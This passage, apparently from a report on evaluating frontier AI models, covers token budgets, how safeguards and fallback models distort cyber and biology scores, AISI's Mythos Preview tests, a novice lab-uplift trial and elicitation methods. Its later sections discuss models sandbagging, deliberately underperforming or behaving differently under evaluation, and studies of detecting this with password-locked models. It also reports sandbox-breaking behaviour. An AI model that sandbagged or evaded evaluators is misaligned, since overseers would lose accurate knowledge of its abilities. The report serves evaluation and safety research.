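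Early results for reasoning models had a similar problem. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than o1 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, but the published results never compared the two at the same cost. The ranking of models can also depend on the budget. In *CyberGym-E2E*, the expensive Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly with a small dollar budget but could get the best results with a large one. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes comparing whole curves of performance against compute, which would show such reversals.

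### Cost per success

A model that rarely succeeds at a task may still pose a risk if attempts are cheap. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, a task that a model solves 5% of the time would cost about $200 per success. Fifty attempts would cost $500, which is well within the means of a small criminal group.

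The cost per success usually falls and then rises as the token cap increases. For example, runs capped at 2 million tokens might cost $1 each and succeed 1% of the time, which works out to $100 per success. With a cap of 10 million, they might cost $4 and succeed 10% of the time, or $40 per success. With a cap of 50 million, they might cost $15 and succeed 15% of the time, or $100 per success again. AISI suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget works for estimating what an attack would cost, but an evaluator looking for the model's limits should go higher, because the success rate in this example is highest at the largest budget.

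On Zero Energy, the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra had no failed runs that would add to its cost. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful runs with GPT-6 Astra were much cheaper than those with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. This comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs, which a real attacker would also have to pay.

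The price of the same number of tokens varies widely between models. The Decoder gives AISI's figures for a range run of 100 million tokens: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also found that the cheaper GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. An evaluator who uses the price of one expensive model to estimate how many tokens an attacker can afford could therefore rule out attacks that are already affordable.

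### Setting a minimum informative budget

AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", a token budget large enough to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that ran out of tokens. The test is whether the model still solves new tasks as the budget grows.

The time a skilled person needs for a task gives a rough starting point for estimating how many tokens a model needs. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to human time to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0. If a one-hour task needs 5 million tokens, a 40-hour task would need between 66 and 200 million. AISI's own rule of thumb is higher, at billions of tokens for a week of work, so this estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, and a typical run needs more.

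The evaluator can then run the hardest tasks with a generous budget and check whether the curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the cap as

$$g=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

where $y$ is the score in percentage points, and treat a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. If a score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61% at 10 million, the slope is 3.3 and the budget is too small.

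This rule is very sensitive to chance on small tests. FrontierMath had 12 tasks with five runs each under each type of feedback, so a single success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 5.5. The opposite error is also possible, because a time limit or a poor harness can stop the model and make the curve look flat. A plateau therefore applies only to the configuration that produced it.

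For misuse evaluations, a token budget that matches what the best-funded relevant actor could spend is enough, even if the score is still rising at that point. If the evaluator can't afford that much, they could at least report how quickly the score was still rising at the cap.

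## Estimating cyber and biological misuse capability

Safeguards rarely intervene on most tasks, but they can block almost every request about hacking or biology. When they do, a score from the public product is very weak evidence of what the model can do without them, and a larger token budget does not help.

Someone misusing the model may also be running stolen weights without the developer's filters. Evaluators cannot set the tasks they care about most, because testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus would mean making one. They use safe proxies, such as a harmless virus or a simulated company network, and must then judge how far success on the proxy carries over to the real task.

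Errors in the two directions also have unequal costs. Restricting a harmless model holds up researchers and security staff, while releasing a dangerous one could lead to a serious attack or an outbreak. If a missed danger costs $r$ times as much as a needless restriction, a developer who wants the lowest expected cost should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds

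$$\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

With an invented $r$ of 20, this is about 4.8%. In the earlier example, a model scored 60% against a threshold of 70%. The probability that it was over the threshold was 0.2% with sampling error alone and 7% with the harness and serving terms included. Ignoring the unknown configuration would therefore lead the developer to release the model rather than restrict it. Nobody knows the right value of $r$, so people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to release the model.

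### How refusals and fallbacks enter a score

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. When they flag one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but this average doesn't apply to dangerous subjects. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

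Evaluators see different behavior depending on how they access the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically switch flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. The API returned a refusal for flagged requests unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback.

Let $f$ be the share of questions the classifiers flag, let $a$ be Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answers, and let $b$ be Opus 4.8's accuracy on the flagged ones. The same run gives three different scores.

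| Treatment of flagged questions | Score | What it describes | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | $(1-f)a$ | The product without a fallback | 55.56% |
| Use the fallback's answers | $(1-f)a+fb$ | The product with a fallback | 93.18% |
| Leave out | $a$ | Fable 5 on the questions it was allowed to answer | 89% to 100% |

Vals AI reported that Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the test correctly by itself, and that the score rose to 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the test, which is the share Opus 4.8 got right after a refusal. It refused at most 44.4%, which is the share Fable 5 didn't answer correctly itself.

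The accuracy of Fable 5's weights on the whole test would be $(1-f)a+fc$, where $c$ is the accuracy the weights would have had on the flagged questions. None of the three scores measures this, and nobody outside Anthropic could observe $c$. Without further assumptions, the weights' accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 56% to 100%. If the weights do at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the flagged questions, the range narrows to between 93% and 100%.

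The same assumption is much less useful for hacking, where the two models' capabilities differ more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored 36.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks. If the classifiers flagged every task, Fable 5 would score zero with refusals counted as failures and about 16.6% with the fallback to Opus 4.8, although its weights can reach 36.7%. A zero is realistic, because Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's own cyber evaluations when flagged requests were blocked.

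Leaving out the flagged tasks changes the mix of tasks, so the score on the rest isn't comparable with another model's score on the full test. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks Opus 4.8 took over partway. The tasks Opus 4.8 took over may have been harder, or it may have done worse on them than Fable 5 would have, and we can't tell which from the pass rates alone.

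Blended scores can also hide how much the safeguards reduce performance on restricted subjects. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the index's tasks involve those subjects.

A refusal can come from the model's training or from the service around it, and the difference matters when the concern is stolen weights. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological questions and counted requests silently dropped by the serving layer separately from refusals written by the model. The rate of silent drops was as high as 78.6%, and separating them changed how the models ranked on expected harm. An evaluator who counted those drops as model refusals would overestimate how often the model would refuse someone running stolen weights without the serving layer.

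Developers can change the safeguards without changing the weights. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. Work such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked. A general biology score from July was therefore out of date by September, while a score on the most dangerous subjects would have changed much less. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, so a biology score that combines both models' answers could rise only because the substitute improved.

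### Testing with safeguards reduced

Because of these problems, evaluators ask for model versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber evaluations use such versions to measure underlying capability, and that the results don't describe how its public products behave. In one series of tests, AISI turned off the cyber classifiers and gave the models live internet access so the models could download tools as a human attacker would.

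Turning off a classifier leaves the weights as they are, including any refusals the model learned in training. A "helpful-only" version has fewer of these refusals because the developer gives it less safety training, but its weights then differ from the product's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using a helpful-only version to test how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. Such a result is good evidence of what someone could get from the released weights with some retraining, as long as the two versions are otherwise alike. An evaluator who is told only that a version is "helpful-only" can't check whether they are.

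Models should be compared under the same test conditions. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering 1,829 published software flaws, while Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. If those safeguards had been on, the gap would have reflected differences in filtering as well as ability.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, then available only to selected organisations, shows how much an evaluator can conclude from a strong but incomplete result. AISI gave the model network access and directed it to attack simulated targets. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of that attack,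 compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The three complete runs out of ten show that the model can do it. They give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds, since a true success rate from about 7% to 65% is compatible with that result.

When a test involves a long chain of steps, failure at one step leaves the later ones untested. For example, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the range with industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT network that comes before them. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems.

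That caution soon proved justified, because AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the model (a copy of the weights saved later in development) and it completed Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint's better record on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress, since a gap that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if nothing had changed. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because neither the earlier checkpoint nor any other model had finished that range. In its report on the newer checkpoint, AISI notes that capability can jump without a new model release. An evaluation labelled only "Mythos Preview" would therefore be ambiguous even if the reader knew everything else about the configuration.

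AISI also did not conclude whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Its ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack "at least" small, weakly defended company networks, once someone had given it access. Extending this lower bound to harder targets required a new range with stronger defences, Zero Energy, because more elicitation on the same ranges would still have tested the model only against easy targets.

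### Epoch AI's review of the public evidence

Most analysts had no access to Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Epoch AI tried to determine from public evidence alone whether the model's hacking abilities had been exaggerated. Epoch AI's confidence differed between vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) and exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack).

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

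Some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement to which version of Mythos Preview was tested. Several published results came from an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger April version that Anthropic gave to its partners. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the models, since both scored near the maximum.

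Epoch AI had to work around incomplete data to build the index. It read some scores off published charts and left out the Cooling Tower successes because AISI had not published the average number of steps. It also had to estimate how many tasks on some benchmarks were possible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 real flaws could lead to the required kind of attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that solved 39% of the tasks would then count as solving 60% of the possible ones. Epoch AI found that its results didn't depend much on this choice, provided the assumed maximum was at least 50%.

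The benchmarks also count success differently. Some use one attempt, while OpenAI's internal cyber ranges allow 16. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts would score 10% under the first rule and 81% under the second. This has little effect on how models rank if each benchmark applied the same rule to every model, but it makes the index much less reliable for estimating what an attacker could do with a given model.

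The model's ability to discover flaws was harder to judge. Twenty-one notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, just as Anthropic's partners began using the model. But Anthropic had offered the partners up to $100 million in usage credits. The May total was 3.6 times the baseline, and 3.6 times as much searching with an older model could have produced the same rise. Outsiders can't tell whether the rise came from a better model or from more searching without knowing how much the partners spent before and after they began using the new model.

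Epoch AI found some support for the sceptical explanation. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and produced four false alarms. Neither case is decisive, because recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large codebase, and a program that other tools have already searched may have few flaws left for any model to find. Epoch AI concluded that there was a clear advance in exploits, but that it was unclear how much practical gain there was in finding flaws on a fixed budget.

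Anthropic's later test on published flaws is a more controlled comparison, though some of those flaws could have been described in a model's training data. Mozilla told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its discovery figures compared with Mythos 5.1. Mozilla's report is stronger evidence of practical value, but it raises the same question about the size of the search.

### The novice laboratory trial

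A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models of the time, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the proxy. The models ran without safety classifiers, so a weak result can't be due to filters.

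Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the model group would have put the ratio above 1.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. Fewer did in both groups, which made the interval wider than planned and left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

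Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For the central sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by these figures gives a rate of about 9% with model access, with a range from roughly 5% to 15%. This analysis is more informative than the main result, but it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, and Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

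Other measures suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials.

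Much of the gap between benchmark and laboratory results may come from the user. Experts write benchmark questions in precise language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Yet heavier users of the models were not clearly more successful, so more use of the same kind would not obviously have helped.

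The result is a poor estimate for the models of late 2026. Models have improved, people have more practice with them, and better harnesses can connect them to specialist biology tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst case for frontier risk. Its upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices using mid-2025 models through ordinary interfaces, and the data don't show how fast that limit should rise. The finding that high benchmark scores can coincide with a small effect in the laboratory probably carries over better. An evaluator who wants to claim a large effect from a newer model's score needs evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results has narrowed.

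### Anthropic's biological threshold judgments

Developers can't wait for an eight-week trial of every model, so they rely on faster tests and expert judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for the synthesis of known kinds and CB-2 for the synthesis of novel ones. In September 2026 it decided to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. According to the system card, the main reasons were that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

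Anthropic made the same CB-2 decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific scenarios. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

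The cards describe uncertainty in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the CB-2 decision as much less clear than for earlier models, and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Opus 5.5, the phrase "treat as having" leaves some doubt about whether the model has CB-1 capabilities. A reader can't tell from either phrase whether Anthropic puts the chance that a model is over the CB-2 threshold at 2% or 30%. With consequences as unequal as in the example above, the two probabilities would call for different decisions.

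thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. The concern is reasonable. If each model needs only to resemble the one before it, a series of small improvements could cross a line without any single comparison showing it. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses partly answers this, because a model that overcame them would fail the same argument, but the cards set no score at which a weakness stops counting.

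The weaknesses may depend on the configuration. The Mythos 5.2 teams also reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. Another harness might have avoided those problems and raised the feasibility scores. A better interface seems less likely to fix poor judgement about what is new, though nobody has shown that it wouldn't. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that it was based mostly on the model's failures in exercises run with people. Such exercises are closer to real use than a multiple-choice test, but they are slow, small and hard for an outsider to repeat.

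The trial by Hong and colleagues compared two randomly assigned groups and reported an interval, but it tested novices and old models. Anthropic's exercise tested a current model with more capable people, but it relied on opinion to estimate what they could have done without the model. The trial gives a reason to distrust such opinions. Over the weeks, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping.

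### From test score to real-world uplift

Uplift is the improvement in a person's chance of success that comes from using the model. For a given person and task, it is

$$U = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it}).$$

A test score measures neither probability. Getting from the score to $U$, and from $U$ to an estimate of harm, takes several steps.

| Step | What the evaluator needs to know | Would knowing the internals and configuration help? |
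|---|---|---|
| From the score to the weights' ability | The harness, token budget, safeguards and serving stack | Yes, a great deal |
| From the proxy to the harmful task | How similar the two tasks are | A little, if training data show what the model practised |
| From the model's ability to a user's success | What the user asks, notices and can carry out | No |
| From success to uplift | What the user could do without the model | No |
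| From one task to a whole plan | Materials, equipment and the other stages | No |
| From a plan to harm | How many people try, and how good the defences are | No |

A test by Anthropic shows the difficulty of estimating misuse capability from proxy tasks. Anthropic tested how well its models could predict the effect of genetic changes on shell assembly in a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. But shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Even with full access to the weights, evaluators would have to test harder traits to learn whether the models' success extends to them.

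A large improvement on one task can barely raise the chance of completing a whole plan if the later steps remain difficult. Suppose a plan has five stages, and a person has an independent 50% chance of completing each. They complete the whole plan about 3% of the time. If a model raises their chance at one stage to 90%, the total rises only to about 6%. If it raises their chance at all five to 90%, the total rises to 59%. A benchmark that covers one stage can't distinguish these cases. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and didn't ask participants to join the tasks into one project, so even a clear success would have left parts of a real plan untested.

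Cyberattacks involve fewer of these steps. A model that takes over a simulated network has carried out the attack itself, and the user may contribute little beyond an instruction and access. Much of the uncertainty can therefore come from hidden details of the harness, budget and safeguards, and most of the rest from how realistic the target is. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials and keep cells alive, unless automated equipment does this. Even an evaluator who knew everything about a model's internals would need a new trial with current models to know how much it helps a novice.

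## Elicitation when the configuration is only partly known

An outside evaluator who knows only part of a closed model's configuration can still search for prompts, tools and budgets that bring out more of the model's ability. The score will be too low if the evaluator searches too little, and it can be too high if the search is careless. For example, an evaluator might have API access to a closed model and 200 practice hacking tasks.

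### Starting with a claim and a known score

The evaluator first writes down a claim about a particular actor, for example that a small criminal group with an ordinary API account could use the model to complete tasks like those in the evaluation. A few genuine successes would support this claim if the group could reproduce the configuration. Claiming that the group could not complete such tasks requires an upper bound, and therefore much more evidence. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists three ways actors differ: their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. The evaluator should also list the unknown parts of the configuration and whether each would probably raise or lower the score.

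Next, the evaluator runs a test on which the model already has a published score. If the result is much lower, the service may be dropping a setting, cutting replies short or using the wrong template. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends making this check on a small exploratory set, which may have only two to five items. A full public benchmark is a better choice because so few items can easily miss a fault. If a fault has cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the model will still get at least four out of five questions right about a third of the time.

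Epoch AI tested whether developers' published scores are a reliable reference by comparing their GPQA Diamond science scores with its own runs for eight models, one from each developer. It found no statistically significant differences. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference was 0.7 points. A large mismatch on this benchmark is therefore more likely to come from the evaluator's setup than from exaggeration by the developer.

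This check would miss small faults. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so only differences larger than about 4 to 6 points counted as significant. Comparing answers question by question would be more sensitive, but the evaluator would need the developer's individual answers. When the weights are public, tests of model identity can also detect smaller changes.

GPQA Diamond has no tool calls, so a service that garbles them could still reproduce a published score on it. An evaluator who plans to test agents should also reproduce a published agent score, using the same harness and budget. Even then, a match shows only that two parties got the same result, which may be well below the model's best.

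### Splitting the tasks

The Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. The evaluator explores 2 to 5 tasks by hand, tunes prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and keeps the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. With the 200 hacking tasks, the evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for scoring. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark doesn't need as large a share for tuning.

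Tuning on the scored tasks inflates the result in two ways. Choosing the best of several configurations favours lucky ones, as in the earlier example of ten equally good harnesses. The evaluator also learns about the specific tasks. Suppose the model fails 80 of the 200 tasks, and the evaluator reads the transcripts and adds hints to the prompt about where to look. If the model then solves 20 of the failed tasks but the hints don't help on any others, the score rises from 60% to 70% while the success rate on new tasks stays at 60%. For the same reason, related tasks, such as two attacks on the same program, belong together in either the tuning set or the scoring set.

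Splitting a benchmark into tuning and test tasks makes the final score less precise. At a success rate of 60%, the 95% interval is about ±14 points with 50 test tasks, compared with ±7 with all 200. An evaluator who has a second, similar benchmark can avoid this loss by tuning on one and scoring on the other.

### Sorting the failures

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines, an early statement of the method, use separate sets of tasks in this way. They sort failed runs by how easily someone could fix the cause.

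| Kind of failure | Example | On the tuning tasks | On the scored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it without fitting the harness to these tasks | Leave it as a failure, or treat it as spurious |

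A failure is spurious if one simple fix would work on nearly any set of tasks. Giving the model more time to check its work isn't such a fix, because it helps on some tasks and wastes the budget on others.

How crashed runs are scored can decide the result. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, and 5 of the other 20 runs end because a tool crashed. The score is 60% if those five count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. Rerunning them is best. If that isn't possible, counting them as successes is reasonable for a cautious estimate of risk but not for a comparison between models.

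Evaluators can fix faults during the final test without breaking the rule against tuning on scored tasks, as long as the fix, such as restarting a crashed container, has nothing to do with what a task requires. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt after reading a failed run is tuning again and needs new tasks for the final score.

Outside evaluators can't always tell why a run failed. For example, an empty reply from a closed model might come from a filter, a timeout or the model itself. The evaluator can report the score twice, once counting the unexplained runs as failures and once counting them as successes.

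METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. Later results suggest that which failures count as real may change as tools improve. METR cited difficulty compressing information on long tasks as an example of a real failure. An evaluator following that example might have recorded GPT-5.6 Sol's memory loss on ARC-AGI-3 as a limit of the model, although changing two settings fixed much of the problem.

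Newer documents have largely replaced these guidelines. AISI's protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a record of negative results. The Network's guidance draws on that protocol and on AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations. But it does not cover agent tests and refers evaluators to other documents for them, including AI 800-2 and a separate METR protocol. METR's way of sorting failures therefore remains useful for agents, whose long runs can fail for many reasons.

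### Tuning, then scoring once

The evaluator varies the prompts, tools and token budget on the tuning tasks, and should also try combinations of these changes. METR's minimum is a harness that lets the model reason before it acts, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context. Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator can stop searching after fixing every spurious failure and either addressing all the major causes of failure or fixing the top five and seeing new ones appear.

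Elicitation effort varies, even within one organisation. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon work and less on the others. METR treats the resulting horizons as lower bounds.

Some patterns in the results suggest the search has gone wrong. A low success rate on easy tasks points to poor elicitation, and occasional success on the very hardest tasks may mean a lucky guess can pass. If the model scores much higher on the tuning tasks than on the scored ones, the evaluator has probably overfitted the harness. Overfitting can also hide ability, because advice written for one set of tasks may mislead the model on another. METR suggests also testing a less tuned harness to see whether the model does better with it on the scored tasks.

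Once the search is over, the evaluator fixes the configuration and runs the scored tasks. The Network asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected. Readers can then see how much searching preceded the score.

### When elicitation supports an upper bound

Everything described so far improves a lower bound on what a model can do. To conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability, an evaluator must argue that no relevant person could get better performance from it than the evaluator did, and that it won't perform better in deployment than it did in the test. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats these as separate problems with separate assumptions.

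Redwood Research calls the first problem human-bounding elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a red team (testers who play the attackers) provides an upper bound only if it is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, and the contractors are probably both more numerous and more skilled.

An outside red team also needs at least as much access as the attackers it imitates. With only an API account, it can imitate the developer's customers but not someone who has stolen the weights.

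The bound holds only for the methods available when the test was run. As researchers publish better harnesses and training techniques, attackers can use them, so the developer has to repeat the test. If a repeat test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can still restrict the model, provided the weights are secure. After a leak or an open release, the developer can no longer do so, and no red team can match the combined effort of everyone who might improve the model.

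Generalization-bounding elicitation is about the model's own behaviour. A model might do better in deployment than in the test because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or had copied a human way of working that suits it badly. Redwood Research describes two ways to rule this out.

An evaluator can prompt a helpful-only version of the model. This requires a complete list of the ways the model might underperform, and confidence that the helpful-only training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. The hardest case is a model that sandbags only on a few critical tasks, because the training may never include those tasks. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were not capable of such targeted sandbagging. That assumption is weaker now. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that frontier models can behave differently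 under evaluation and imitate less capable systems.

Alternatively, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill itself, or on a safe proxy for it. This works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, so that training can correct it. Suppose a model holds back on only one of ten tasks, and the evaluator trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. Half the time, that task will be in the test set, and the model will not be trained on it directly. The training signal must also penalise underperformance, which is difficult if nobody can demonstrate or recognise the model's best work.

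### What fine-tuning can reveal

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tested whether fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, training on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one area of maths also recovered hidden ability in the others.

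Demonstrations from a weaker model did not restore full performance, and adding more of them did not help. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise good answers, often recovered most of the ability, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer by chance. Evaluators could face both problems with a model that is better at the task than they are.

Training a model on human demonstrations could also make it perform worse, because the way humans work may not suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, according to Redwood Research.

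Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well evaluators can identify models that conceal their capabilities. One group prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second group had to identify those two. Without training the models, the second group judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three ordinary ones. When it was allowed to train the models, it judged two correctly.

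Fine-tuning was better at restoring performance than this result suggests. One correct demonstration of the right task brought both underperforming models up to at least their full ability. But the evaluators ran out of time to train on tool use, the only area where one of the models, Oak, underperformed. In a later analysis, a single tool-use demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 points, while training on other tasks had almost no effect.

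Training the two models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't recover the hidden ability in either, although it had worked in some earlier studies. A helpful-only version is therefore an unreliable substitute for fine-tuning on the task itself.

Fine-tuning can also add ability that wasn't hidden. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain came from something other than removing the lock. One of the ordinary models gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that hidden and missing skills are hard to tell apart because a model can behave the same way before training in either case. The difference hardly matters for an attacker who can fine-tune the model, since they can use both kinds of gain. But counting newly taught ability would overstate the risk in a claim about the product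 as customers use it.

Newer experiments make the early results look somewhat optimistic. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces test models that resist prompting and, in part, further training. Success on password-locked models therefore doesn't guarantee success on a model that hides a skill more robustly.

Fine-tuning is also no longer the only effective elicitation method. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing the internal computations of eleven locked models recovered 94% to 101% of their hidden performance. The method requires access to those internals, and it is unclear whether it would work on a model that sandbags without having been trained to.

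An evaluator without fine-tuning access loses the most reliable way to tell a hidden skill from a missing one, and can't measure how much capability an attacker with the weights could add by training. More prompting can't replace fine-tuning, since Taylor and colleagues found prompting unreliable. The evaluator can still set an upper bound on what people with only API access could get from the model, but should state that the bound assumes the model was not sandbagging.

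### Can past gaps set a safety margin?

Evaluators can allow for imperfect elicitation by adding a safety margin to the score. If $s$ is the measured score, $m$ the margin and $T$ the threshold for stricter handling, the model passes only if

$$s + m < T.$$

In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that the margin $m$ covers likely gains from more elicitation, scale and time. The guidelines give no formula for $m$, and the obvious basis for one is the gains that better elicitation has produced.

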